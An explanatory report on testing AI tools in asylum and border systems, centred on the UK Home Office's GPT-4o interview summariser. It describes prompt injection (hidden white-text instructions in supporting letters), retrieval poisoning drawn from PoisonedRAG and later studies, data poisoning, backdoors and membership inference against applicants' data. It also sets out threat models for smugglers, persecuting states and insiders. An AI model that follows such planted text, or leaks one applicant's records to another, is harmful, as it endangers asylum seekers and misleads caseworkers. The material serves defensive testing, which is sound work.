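# Testing AI systems for data poisoning and leaks of personal data, with asylum and border control as the main case

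## What does it mean to test the security of an AI system?

Testing the security of an AI system means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find out whether someone hostile could do the same. Testers try to mislead the system through its inputs, corrupt it through its training data, or draw out personal information it holds. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary for it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

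Asylum and border control is a hard case for this kind of testing. Applicants supply much of the data themselves, so a hostile person may be able to feed material to the software without breaking into any system. Leaked records could also endanger the people in them. An asylum interview records who fled, from whom, and often which relatives stayed behind, and a persecuting state could use those details to find the applicant or the relatives.

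### One tool, from training to use

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to write short summaries of asylum interview transcripts. Staff usually record and transcribe the interview, and the official who decides the claim may have to read 50 pages or more. In a 2024 pilot, officials who had the summary got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and went into full use in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that opposes the tool.

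GPT-4o is a large language model. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next fragment of a word is; software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation depends on the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers, and training is the process that sets them. Developers start with more or less arbitrary parameters and run through an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. At each step the training software compares the model's prediction with the fragment that really came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the right answer would have been more likely. Write θ for the parameters, x for a batch of text and L for the size of the prediction error. One step is then

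θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old), x)

where ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nobody writes a rule that a summary should mention torture. Whatever the model does with a transcript comes out of a vast number of these small corrections.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it on example answers that people have written. An asylum agency could go further and fine-tune a model on 5,000 old transcripts paired with summaries that caseworkers wrote (the number is invented). Whether an agency has done so matters a great deal for privacy, because its applicants' records shape the model's parameters only if it has. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* criticises the Home Office for not clarifying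 what fine-tuning the model behind its summariser has had.

Using the finished model is called inference. Software joins a set of instructions, the prompt, to the transcript, and the model generates a summary. The model's parameters do not change during this process, which is presumably what the Home Office means when it says that the tool "does not learn and change based on user interaction". The Open Rights Group calls that claim unverified and points out that Microsoft, whose cloud platform runs the model, regularly replaces model versions. Both could be right, because a tool that learns nothing from applicants can still behave differently after its model is replaced. Earlier test results may then no longer apply.

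The last idea is retrieval, which means searching a document collection and passing the results to a language model along with the question. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in a country by finding and summarising the Home Office's own country notes. The Home Office has published little about how this tool works, but the Department for Business and Trade's *Launching DBT's first public facing AI feature* (2025) describes a typical design, used in a tool that helps firms find funding. Software converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores the embeddings in an index. It then puts the user's question into a template, finds the documents closest to the question in meaning, and passes everything to the language model. The documents never become part of the model's parameters,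 so replacing one can immediately change the next answer that draws on it.

### Where personal data sits

Personal data can sit in five places in a system like this, and a tester has to check each of them separately.

1. The training set: the transcripts and summaries that developers collected for training or fine-tuning, usually in ordinary files.
2. The model's parameters, which can retain traces of those records, sometimes word for word.
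3. A reference database, meaning the collection that retrieval searches. Country notes should contain little about individual applicants. A tool that searched past case files would be another matter.
4. The text supplied at the time of use. For the summariser this is the whole interview.
5. The logs, which are the copies of inputs and outputs that software keeps for fault-finding or audit. A log can hold a complete transcript in a place that nobody thinks of as a case file.

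According to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office summariser's model runs on Microsoft's platform, while the data is stored in Amazon's cloud. The group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) explains that the original transcript and audio are also kept so that applicants and their lawyers can have them. It is harder to establish how long any logs are kept. The natural place to look would be the data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation records what personal data it processes and at what risk. In April 2026, a Home Office minister told Parliament that the department had not yet confirmed whether it would publish one for either tool (Tapp, *Asylum*, 2026).

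Deleting the training set does not remove its information from the model's parameters, although people often assume it does. A toy model with a single parameter shows why. Suppose that four applicants are aged 22, 31, 40 and 27, and that "training" consists of computing their average age, 30. If the list is then deleted, the model still gives 30, because the average is stored separately from the list. Someone who knows the first three ages can also use the average to recover the fourth. The four ages must total 120, and subtracting the three known ages, which total 93, leaves 27.

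A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, and each record's influence is spread across them and mixed with the influence of everything else, so there is no row to delete. The model can also store far more detail than a single average can. Vassilev and colleagues report that language models, when given the exact words that came before a piece of personal information in the training text, sometimes continue with the real email address, phone number or location.

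Removing a record's influence therefore means changing the model itself. This can be done by retraining without the record, either from scratch or from a copy saved before training reached it, or by adjusting the existing parameters to try to cancel the record's effect. Adjusting the parameters is cheaper, but retraining gives the stronger privacy guarantee. Retraining a large model can be very expensive, so an agency that promises to erase an applicant's data after fine-tuning a model on it is making a costly commitment.

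### Three kinds of attack

The simplest attack gives a misleading input to a finished model. In evasion, an attacker alters an input to a system that sorts or matches things, such as a face matcher, so that it gives a wrong output. Against a language model, the attack usually takes the form of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model processes and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a supporting letter in an asylum file contains an instruction to the summarising software that the caseworker never notices. The software follows it and leaves a contradiction out of the summary.

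In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training records so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. For example, a contractor preparing fine-tuning data could slip in altered examples in which asylum claims from one region always get thin, dismissive summaries. The finished model would then summarize real applicants' claims from that region the same way, even after the contractor has left.

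In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to output text or other records that it was trained on. For example, someone working for a foreign intelligence service might type the opening of a typical asylum interview into a model that an agency fine-tuned on real interviews. The model might then continue with the name and home village of an actual applicant.

An attacker can do harm without recovering any text from the training data. In an attack known as membership inference, the attacker judges from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If that data consisted of asylum interviews, an attacker who finds that the record was included learns that the person claimed asylum. Personal data can also leak from the reference database or from text supplied at the time of use. Vassilev and colleagues note that a language model can reproduce database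 rows or document text it was only supposed to summarise when a user just asks for them.

The taxonomy also covers attacks that slow or disable a system, and attempts to bypass a developer's restrictions on what a model will produce. Both are real problems, but a corrupted file or a leak of an applicant's personal data is more serious for an asylum agency.

### How this differs from a penetration test

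Organisations already hire specialists to try to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. This is called a penetration test. For example, the specialists might find that a web form lets a visitor read other people's files. An engineer then traces the fault to a few lines of code or a wrong setting and corrects it, and the specialists confirm that the same attack no longer works.

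An AI system needs this sort of test as well, because if a stranger can open the cloud storage that holds the transcripts, it hardly matters how well the language model behaves. But a penetration test of the servers can find no problems while the summariser still follows instructions in a supporting letter. The code may all work as intended, since the fault lies in behaviour that the model acquired in training, and no engineer can point to the parameter that causes it. Retraining or an extra filter may make the behaviour rarer without removing it. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, which can often rest on formal proofs. Widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable proofs, and developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work.

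Repeating a test is also less straightforward, because the software typically picks each word fragment at random according to a set of probabilities. The same transcript and prompt can produce different summaries on different runs, so an attack that fails once may succeed later with nothing changed. Testers therefore run an attack many times and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it achieves its stated goal. If 6 out of 200 runs succeed, the rate is 3%.

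That figure means little until the tester says what counted as an attempt and what counted as success. "The summary left out the contradiction" is a stricter goal than "the summary changed", and will give a lower rate. Nor is 3% necessarily small. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance, has a chance of 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, of succeeding at least once. An applicant who gets one interview and one summary is in a much weaker position. (All these figures are invented, and how far a test can pin such a rate down is a statistical problem of its own.)

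Results also depend on what the tester could see. A tester with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, design and training data, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box tests show what the best-informed attacker could do, which is useful even when no real attacker knows that much. Black-box tests are closer to what most outsiders could do. Much real testing falls in between. For example, a Home Office tester can read the summariser's prompt, which the department has refused to disclose to the public, but not GPT-4o's parameters, which OpenAI does not release. Testers who report that an attack failed should always state which kind of access they had.

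Measuring how well a detector works takes two numbers. For a filter that looks for planted instructions in applicants' documents, the true positive rate is the share of tampered documents it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent documents it flags. Suppose 20 documents in 10,000 contain planted instructions, and the filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% (invented figures again). It catches 18 of the 20, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 innocent documents, so roughly 85% of its alarms concern people who did nothing wrong. In an asylum system, where an accusation of tampering could damage an applicant's credibility, the false positive rate deserves at least as much attention as the number of attacks caught. The same two rates apply to membership inference, where the attacker's guesses about who was in the training data take the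 place of the filter's alarms.

### Security, accuracy and bias

Agencies test AI systems for accuracy and bias as well as security, and these tests are easy to confuse. Accuracy testing measures how often a system is wrong in ordinary use. Bias testing measures whether its errors, or the decisions that follow, fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Security testing examines whether an adversary can make the system fail by choosing its inputs or training records.

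The summariser's pilot included a real accuracy test. The Home Office reports that technical specialists checked every summary before officials used it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Lawyers call that rate worryingly high in a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, and object that outsiders cannot tell what sort of errors these were. The model might have invented facts, lost details from the middle of a long transcript, or missed something the applicant only implied. The lawyers also fault the evaluation of the policy search tool for asking users how confident they felt in its accuracy instead of measuring that accuracy. That complaint seems fair, since a fluent summary can inspire confidence even when it is wrong.

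The bias test was weaker. The Home Office compared outcomes with and without the summariser and found no significant difference for the most common nationality. The pilot logged 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group, which the Home Office conceded was too few to check every characteristic.

We could learn little about security from either result, even if the pilot had been ten times larger. An error rate is an average over the cases that happen to come in, and an attacker's case won't be typical of those. A summariser could summarise 99% of ordinary interviews correctly and still fail nearly every time somebody plants a well-chosen sentence in a file. Conversely, a tool might resist every attack the testers tried but lose details from the middle of long transcripts.

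A summary can omit a contradiction because the model made an error or because someone planted an instruction to leave it out, and the results can look identical. The specialists who withdrew the faulty summaries could have caught either kind of omission, but as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to fool the software in the interviews they checked. None of the six questions in the Home Office evaluation concerned an adversary. They covered productivity, the quality of decisions, unintended consequences, whether the tools gave the necessary information, how users felt about them, and cost. The department may have tested for attacks separately, but its published evaluation reports no such test.

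## Who might attack an asylum or border system, and what could they reach?

Testers can't try every attack on every part of a system, so they start with a threat model, a description of who might attack the system, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model can cover the same five points. For example, a smuggling network might want asylum summaries to leave out the contradictions in its clients' accounts.

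The type of system is either predictive or generative. Predictive systems give a label or a number, such as a face match, an estimated age or a risk score, while generative systems produce new text or images. The summariser is generative, so prompt injection is at least possible. An age estimator takes no instructions, so the network would have to alter the photograph instead. The stage of attack is either training or deployment. The network could attack at either stage for the same purpose, by corrupting the examples that developers train on or by planting an instruction in one client's interview. Its goal is what the taxonomy calls an integrity violation, which means making the system produce the attacker's preferred output. Other attackers might want an availability breakdown, so that nobody can use the system, or a privacy compromise, in which information leaks.

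An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs it gets in use. An attacker may also have query access, which means being able to submit inputs and see the results. The taxonomy's remaining capability, label limit, is a restriction, because the attacker can supply training examples but not the correct answers that go with them. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning. Asylum applicants would fit this description fairly well if an agency fine-tuned a model on old cases, since they would have supplied the words in the transcripts but caseworkers would have written the summaries.

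To use a backdoor, an attacker usually has to plant a pattern in the training data and later put the same pattern in an input. One applicant with one interview would struggle to do both, but a network with hundreds of clients over several years might manage it if the agency trains on old cases.

An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from full (white-box) to little or none (black-box), and the taxonomy calls everything in between gray-box. A gray-box attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters, or hold data that closely resembles the training data. A law firm with copies of its clients' interview transcripts would hold such data without having stolen anything.

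Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. An agency's threat model has to put them back in.

### The systems in use

The UK's policy search tool and summariser both run on GPT-4o. The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, nine months before the summariser's full launch, and the company Methods Analytics helped develop both, according to the Open Rights Group.

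The UK uses a good deal of other software on migrants and travellers. Open Rights Group's October 2026 press release, *New report*, lists live facial recognition at the border, age estimation, software that sifts through irregular entrants' phones, and a tool that flags possible sham marriages with a red or green light. It also lists Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which officials use to prioritise and assess cases. The list comes from a campaign group, which says officials often cite national security when they refuse to give details. It is not quite clear whether age estimation is already in use. The press release lists it as a current use, but the legal opinion published as Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) cites a July 2025 ministerial announcement that made it subject to further testing.

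Germany's asylum agency uses dialect recognition software, which estimates from a short recording which dialect an applicant speaks. Officials treat the result as a clue to where the person comes from.

The largest system is the EU's Entry/Exit System, which registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU. It records passport details, biometric data and each entry and exit, according to EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry. Gov.pl's *Full implementation of the Entry/Exit System across Europe* (2026) describes it as fully operational since 10 April 2026 at the external borders of 29 countries. However, in an October letter covered in Newsbomb's *Επιστολή Φον ντερ Λάιεν*, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, asked countries that had not finished introducing the system to do so by the end of the year. She wrote that it had recorded more than 204 million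 entries and exits. Many crossings have had the biometric checks switched off, according to Biometric Update's *EU plans new digital travel app as part of new system*. A threat model has to describe the border as it actually runs, because where staff have switched off the biometrics, there is no face match that an attacker could deceive or that could catch an impostor.

Sweden and Portugal already let travellers register in advance with a phone app that scans the passport and checks the traveller's face. The EU plans an app that would also accept data for the Entry/Exit System. Apps like these use the traveller's own phone camera instead of one in a border booth, so an attacker can prepare without an officer watching.

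ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, has not started. *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) reported another postponement in August. Von der Leyen has since announced a 2027 launch but no exact date (Kurir, *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*). Software will process the online applications and should answer most within minutes, but those that need a manual check will take longer (Narcity, *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*).

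The ETIAS law provides for screening applicants against risk indicators, which officials are to build partly from Entry/Exit System statistics on overstays and refusals. Wrong records in the Entry/Exit System could therefore distort ETIAS screening.

### Applicants, smugglers, states, insiders and suppliers

Most applicants have no intention of attacking the system. The few who might try, or an unscrupulous adviser acting for them, would want a summary that emphasises the strong parts of a claim and omits the weak ones, but they have limited ways to influence it. The Home Office describes the summariser as a tool for interview transcripts, so an instruction planted in a supporting letter would not reach it unless the department also gave it documents. Otherwise, the applicant would have to say the instruction aloud to the interviewing official, often through an interpreter.

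The applicant also couldn't see whether the attack had worked. According to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office doesn't show applicants the summaries or tell them that it uses AI in their cases. Applicants can therefore put text into the system but can't see its output, so they have no useful query access. An adviser could test the attack on a similar commercial model, but wouldn't know the Home Office's prompt.

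A smuggling network can make many attempts and sell a method that works. It also slowly learns which clients got through. Once ETIAS opens, probing the system could become much cheaper, since 50 applications at €20 each would cost €1,000. Most answers should come within minutes, so a long wait would be a sign that the software had referred the case to a person. Each application needs a passport, which limits experiments, but a smuggling network has access to its clients' passports.

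A persecuting state mostly wants to read the data, to learn who has claimed asylum, where they live now and whom they named in their interviews. Only staff use the UK tools, so the state has no obvious way to query them from outside. It would have to recruit an insider, break into a supplier or steal a caseworker's login. It could also send someone to claim asylum, but that person would learn no more than any other applicant.

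Such a state does have an unusual way to get text into the system. Policy search draws almost entirely on Home Office documents, and the people who compile country notes rely partly on published sources, some of which a government may control. That government could use old-fashioned propaganda, such as a reassuring story about prison conditions in the official press. Human researchers would have to accept the story before it entered a country note, but if they did, the tool could repeat it to every official who asked about prisons in that country. A government also issues the passports that border systems use to check identity, so a hostile one can supply genuine documents with false contents.

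An insider already has much of the access that the others lack. Caseworkers can query both tools as part of their job, interpreters affect the wording of the transcript, and an engineer may be able to open the prompt, the logs or any training data. The motive could be money, political conviction, threats against relatives abroad or a wish to see more claims refused. The Open Rights Group points out that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the original material, so a doctored summary could go unnoticed.

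AI tools could also make an insider's spying easier. Copying thousands of case files takes time and may set off an alarm. But if a retrieval tool covered past cases, the insider could ask it which applicants had mentioned a particular opposition party, and the request would look like ordinary work. Nothing published suggests that the UK's policy search tool covers case files.

An honest supplier of models or data may still carry someone else's attack into an agency. Suppliers can reach more than applicants can, including the model's parameters and source code, and they may serve several agencies at once. Most of the technology in the UK immigration system comes from American, Israeli and other foreign defence and security companies, according to the Open Rights Group. Suppliers also change, which can leave a threat model listing the wrong people. Biometric Update reports that eu-LISA, the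 agency that runs the EU's large border databases, has sued the consortium it first hired for the Entry/Exit System's back end and brought in another.

### When being in the data is the secret

Membership inference can show that a person's record is in a model's training data. If the data comes from asylum interviews, that alone reveals that the person applied for asylum. The same attack on a supermarket's data would do customers little harm, since it would show only where they shop.

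A persecuting state would already know something about the people it is looking for, which makes the attack more dangerous. In an invented example, the state has a list of 1,000 activists who have disappeared, and the training data contains interviews with 300 of them. A membership inference attack that recognises 40% of the people in the data and wrongly flags 1% of the others would name 127 activists, of whom 120 had claimed asylum. If the state tried the same attack on 100,000 ordinary citizens, of whom only 50 were in the data, it would get about 20 correct names and 1,000 false ones. The attack has the same error rates in both cases, but only the first list of names is much use to a secret police force. The seven wrongly named activists would be in danger too, since their families could face reprisals for asylum claims the activists never made.

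Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, so the attacker needs something close to the text of that record. Outsiders rarely have an interview transcript, but a state that imprisoned the applicant may know the dates, the prison and the names of the guards. Whether those details would be enough depends on the model and the attack.

How sensitive it is to reveal that someone is in a dataset depends on why people are in it. An entry in the Entry/Exit System ordinarily shows that someone from outside the EU made a short visit, as millions of people do. Being in a set of asylum applicants' photographs used to train a face matcher would be far more sensitive, although both datasets contain faces. Attacks can also expose groups. Vassilev and colleagues use the term property inference for attacks that uncover a general fact about the training data, for example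 that many of the interviews came from members of one religious minority in one town. They also warn that using cryptography to keep training data secret does not prevent privacy attacks, because people can still extract information by querying the finished model.

EU asylum law protects even the fact that someone has applied for asylum. Article 30 of Directive 2013/32/EU prohibits member states, when they examine a case, from disclosing to the alleged persecutors either information about an individual application or the fact that one has been made. It also prohibits them from seeking information from the alleged persecutors in a way that would reveal the application and endanger the applicant or relatives. Regulation 2024/1348, which replaces the directive for applications made since 12 June 2026, keeps this protection. The UK did not take part in the 2013 directive, but its Immigration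 Rules contain a similar prohibition.

Lawmakers presumably had officials' letters and embassy enquiries in mind, and it isn't obvious that a successful membership inference attack would count as disclosure by the authority. The applicant would be in the same danger whether or not it did. A tester should therefore treat confirmation that someone applied as a leak, even if no other data gets out.

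### What a hosted model can leak

A hosted model that has never trained on case files cannot leak them from its parameters. Call the applicant's file r, the model's parameters θ, and all the text supplied with a request c. The probabilities of the next word fragment depend only on θ and c, so we can write the chance of any particular output as

P(output | θ, c)

If nobody trained the model on r or on anything derived from it, θ is the same as it would be if the applicant had never claimed asylum and r did not exist. If c also contains nothing from r, every possible output is exactly as likely as it would be in that case. An attacker therefore can't tell from the outputs whether the applicant claimed asylum. This holds however clever the attacker's questions are, because the question is itself part of c.

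Both conditions can fail. If the applicant once gave a newspaper interview and the article ended up in OpenAI's training data, the model might repeat parts of the story, but it would have got them from the newspaper rather than the agency's file.

The condition on c fails every time the summariser is used as intended, because the supplied text has to include the interview. The caseworker on the case is supposed to see the interview, but it leaks if the text reaches somebody else, perhaps through a software fault that mixes up two sessions or a log that too many people can open. The prompt is another possible route. Developers often put worked examples into a prompt to show a model what they want, and if one of these were a real interview, it would be sent with every later request. The summariser's prompt is secret, so outsiders can't rule this out.

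Outsiders can't check the condition on θ either. The Home Office appears to have made no public statement on whether it fine-tuned either tool on case files, and the legal opinion for the Open Rights Group notes that the source of the training data is unpublished. The department says the summariser does not learn from user interaction, but it could have been fine-tuned on old cases before anyone used it.

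The Open Rights Group also suggests that caseworkers' edits might influence later prompts, which it calls "shadow training". The name is slightly misleading, since a new prompt changes c but not θ. Even so, an edited summary of a real case could end up in a later prompt.

### Systems against attacks

The table below shows how the main attacks apply to each system. The summariser has two rows because what a tester has to look for depends on whether it has been fine-tuned. The entries are based on how such systems generally work, so they are places to test, not findings of weakness in any named system.

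| System | Misleading input during use | Poisoned training data | Leak from the parameters | Leak from context, database or logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser, never trained on case files | Applicant speaks an instruction at interview; interpreter or insider alters the transcript | Only through the model's supplier | No leak of case files | Whole interviews, to an insider, a supplier or an intruder |
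| Summariser, fine-tuned on case files | The same | Contractor alters examples; applicants influence transcripts but not summaries | Interview text, or the fact that someone applied | The same |
| Policy search | Insider edits a country note; a state influences its sources | Only through the model's supplier, unless the agency fine-tunes it | No leak of case files, unless the agency fine-tunes it on them | Officials' questions, which may describe an applicant |
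| Face matching at the border | Traveller presents a false face or an altered photograph | Supplier or contractor mislabels or adds images | Facts about the people whose photographs trained the matcher | Biometric templates, passport details and movements |
| Age estimation | Applicant changes their appearance; someone swaps the photograph | Contractor attaches wrong ages to photographs | The fact that someone applied, if applicants' photographs trained it | Photographs and estimated ages |
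| Dialect recognition | Applicant imitates a dialect or plays a recording | Contractor attaches wrong dialects to recordings | The fact that someone applied, if applicants' recordings trained it | Voice recordings and results |
| Risk screening of travellers (ETIAS, not yet running) | Applicant gives false answers; a network tries out different ones | False overstay or refusal records distort the indicators | Little about individuals, if the indicators describe only groups | Application forms and the results of checks |
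| Case prioritisation | Insider or applicant changes the recorded details | Insider alters past cases, if developers trained the tool on them | Facts about past cases, if developers trained the tool on them | Immigration histories and priority ratings |

The policy search tool in the table could leak personal data through its chat logs, a risk that is easy to miss. An official might type in an applicant's home village, religion and political party to get a more useful answer, and a log of such questions could identify the applicant even without a name.

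A filled cell does not show how likely the attack is. Vassilev and colleagues measure risk by the extent of a threat and the severity of its outcome, but they set no acceptable level of risk because that depends on the application. For the UK summariser, a sensible first step is to check who can open the stored interviews and any logs, since the interviews certainly exist and a leak could expose whole accounts at once. Testing the model's parameters for traces of case files is worthwhile only if the model was trained on those files, which the tester can find out by asking the developers and checking their training records.

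## Can text in a file mislead a language model or make it disclose other records?

A language model processes the whole interview when it writes a summary, so any sentence in the interview can affect the summary, even if the model was never trained on case files. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in the interview that might distort the summary or, if the software can also reach other people's files, make the software disclose them.

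### One stream of text

When a caseworker asks for a summary, the software joins the Home Office's prompt and the transcript into a single text. Call the prompt s and the transcript d. The model then computes the probability of each possible next word fragment as

P(next fragment | θ, s + d)

where θ is its parameters and s + d is simply one text followed by the other. Nothing in this calculation enforces a boundary between the two. Developers do put markers between them, and they train models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in the transcript that resembles an instruction. But the markers are just more text, and the priority is a tendency that the model acquired in training, so it can fail.

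Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites use a language called SQL to pass what visitors type to a database. On a badly built site, a visitor could type a database command into the box for a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers can now send the command and the surname separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent fix. It instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' name for a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks.

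Developers distinguish direct from indirect injection, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's current flagship model. In direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, as a caseworker would by trying to make the summariser reveal its secret prompt. In indirect injection, the instruction is in material from someone else. An instruction spoken by an applicant during the interview would be indirect, because the applicant never operates the tool.

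An attacker can use either method to change a model's output or to obtain data. Vassilev and colleagues list both methods under integrity violations and under privacy compromises. A tester needs a separate test for each goal, because a model could produce a flawless summary and still send a stranger's address to the attacker.

### Instructions in an applicant's own evidence

David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. An asylum applicant could do the same in a supporting letter by using white text on a white page. Software that extracts text from a file usually discards the colour, so the model receives the hidden sentence like the rest of the text, while the caseworker sees an ordinary letter. A tester can look for hidden text by running text recognition on an image of each page and comparing the result with the extracted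 text.

Hidden text would become a realistic threat to the Home Office summariser only if the department gave it documents as well as transcripts. An applicant might then be able to change the summary but probably could not steal data, because the tool is meant to summarise one applicant's case and only staff see the output.

Blocking suspicious phrases is a poor defence because, as David C points out, attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Asylum files are also full of genuine orders, such as a militia's letter telling the applicant to leave the village or a summons to appear in court on a certain date. A filter that deleted everything resembling an instruction could delete the evidence of persecution. It is safer to mark the applicant's text clearly as material to assess, which makes injection harder but not impossible.

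### Testing whether an instruction changes the summary

Testers can measure the effect of a planted instruction by having the model summarize fictional interviews with and without it, then comparing the summaries.

1. Write 200 fictional transcripts, each as long as a real interview. Include facts on which a decision could turn, such as two conflicting dates for the same arrest.
2. Make two versions of each transcript. In the marked version, the applicant's answers include a harmless marker instruction, for example to leave the second date out of the summary. In the clean version, put an ordinary sentence of the same length in the same place, so that the extra text alone can't explain a difference.
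3. Summarise the clean version twice and the marked version once, using the same prompt, model version and settings as in real use. Repeat the whole exercise several times, because outputs vary from run to run.
4. Pair the marked summary with the first clean summary, and pair the two clean summaries with each other. Shuffle all the pairs and give them to experienced caseworkers or asylum lawyers who don't know which are which.
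5. Ask these assessors to record every difference that could affect the decision, such as a missing date or a different persecutor, and to ignore mere changes of wording.

Suppose that in one round the assessors find decision-relevant differences in 6% of the clean pairs and 15% of the marked pairs (these figures are invented). The 6% baseline comes from chance alone, since both summaries in a clean pair started from the same text. The marker therefore seems to have added 9 percentage points. A tester who skipped the second clean summary would have attributed all 15 points to the marker. If the baseline had also been 15%, the marked transcripts would have provided no evidence that the instruction did anything.

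With 200 pairs of each kind, 12 clean pairs and 30 marked pairs would differ, and the 95% margin of error would put the increase at roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. Ten transcripts with 20 runs each would also give 200 pairs, but would support a general claim less well, because those ten might be unusually easy to manipulate. Testers should also vary the wording, language and position of the marker.

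It helps to also count the exact change the marker was meant to cause. Summaries might lose the second date by chance in only 1% of clean pairs. A rise from 1% to 10% stands out much more clearly than a rise from 6% to 15%, although both are nine points.

If the baseline shows that 6% of clean pairs differ in ways that matter, then what an official learns about some honest applicants depends on the particular run of the software. That variation could easily affect more people than prompt injection does.

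### Documents planted in a searched collection

An attacker who can't alter an applicant's file may be able to add a document to a collection the tool searches. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an attacker who could neither read the collection nor query the language model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker also had no access to the search software.

Search software of this kind turns the question and each text into embeddings, scores how similar they are, and passes the k highest-scoring texts to the language model. A planted text must score high enough to be among those k texts and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues gave each planted text a part that resembled the question and a short passage that stated the false answer as fact.

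The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public datasets and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. In the main test, the software picked five texts from a collection of about 2.7 million. When the researchers planted five texts per question, the model gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions, even in the harder version. Without the attack, it had answered 70% correctly. They counted an attack as successful if the model's response contained the chosen wrong answer, and they also checked by hand. The two methods mostly agreed, though for GPT-4 the hand count was 92% and the automatic one 97%.

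Planted texts that contained only the question were retrieved, but they produced the chosen wrong answer only 3% of the time. Planted texts that ordered the model to give the wrong answer worked for 62% of the questions. False facts were therefore more effective than orders on this dataset, and a filter that looks for instructions would not have flagged them.

The 97% success rate was measured under conditions that favored the attacker. The researchers planted five texts and the model received five, so nearly everything it received was false. The success rate fell when the model received more texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the attack works only if the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested one planted document per question, and its attack weakened as the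 collection grew, because more genuine texts could be retrieved instead. However, its planted documents were harder to spot. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing flagged 14.7% of them, compared with 56.7% of those from PoisonedRAG.

A planted document can do harm by pushing genuine evidence out of the top k retrieved documents, even before the model has followed any instruction. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) covers this effect. An official who asked about prison conditions could then get a summary that contains nothing false but omits the one report of torture.

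Planting a document in the UK's policy search tool would be much harder than editing a Wikipedia page, because the tool relies on the Home Office's own country notes. But the collection is small, so a false document that did get in would probably compete with fewer genuine ones. Officials also ask open questions, such as whether a family could live safely in another part of the country, unlike the short factual ones in the PoisonedRAG experiment. Nobody can infer a success rate for this tool from the published experiments. The Open Rights Group notes that one caseworker in the pilot complained of missing source references. Without them, an official would struggle to trace a false statement to the page it came from.

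If an agency adds a filter for planted documents, testers need its true and false positive rates. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports both, counting only documents that the search retrieved. The paper's attack success rate covers all questions, including those for which the search retrieved no planted document. Which questions are counted can change the rate a good deal. To take invented figures, if planted documents reach the model for 40 out of 100 questions and produce 30 false answers, the attack success rate is 30% over all questions but 75% over those 40.

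### From one person's file to another's

A tool that searched past case files would help caseworkers find out how colleagues had treated similar claims, but it could also reveal one applicant's details in another's case. Any agency that builds one will have to decide where to enforce its access rules.

If the software searches every file and relies on a prompt to stop the model from revealing those the caseworker may not see, the confidential text is already in the model's input. The rule protecting it is just another sentence in that input, and a planted instruction or an awkward question may cause the model to break it. It is safer for the software to search only the files that the caseworker may read and pass the best matches to the model. No instruction can then extract a forbidden file from the input, because the file isn't there, although a model trained on the file could still leak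 it from its parameters. Even a message such as "two results withheld" could be a leak if the caseworker had searched for a name, since it would suggest that the person had applied for asylum.

Giving a tool the same permissions as its user may still give it too much access. Suppose a caseworker has 40 open cases and the tool can read every file she can. An instruction hidden in one applicant's letter could make the tool retrieve another applicant's address without breaking any rule about what she may see. David C repeats a principle from an online discussion between two developers, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Applicants may not read each other's files, so the tool shouldn't have access to other applicants' files while it processes one applicant's letter.

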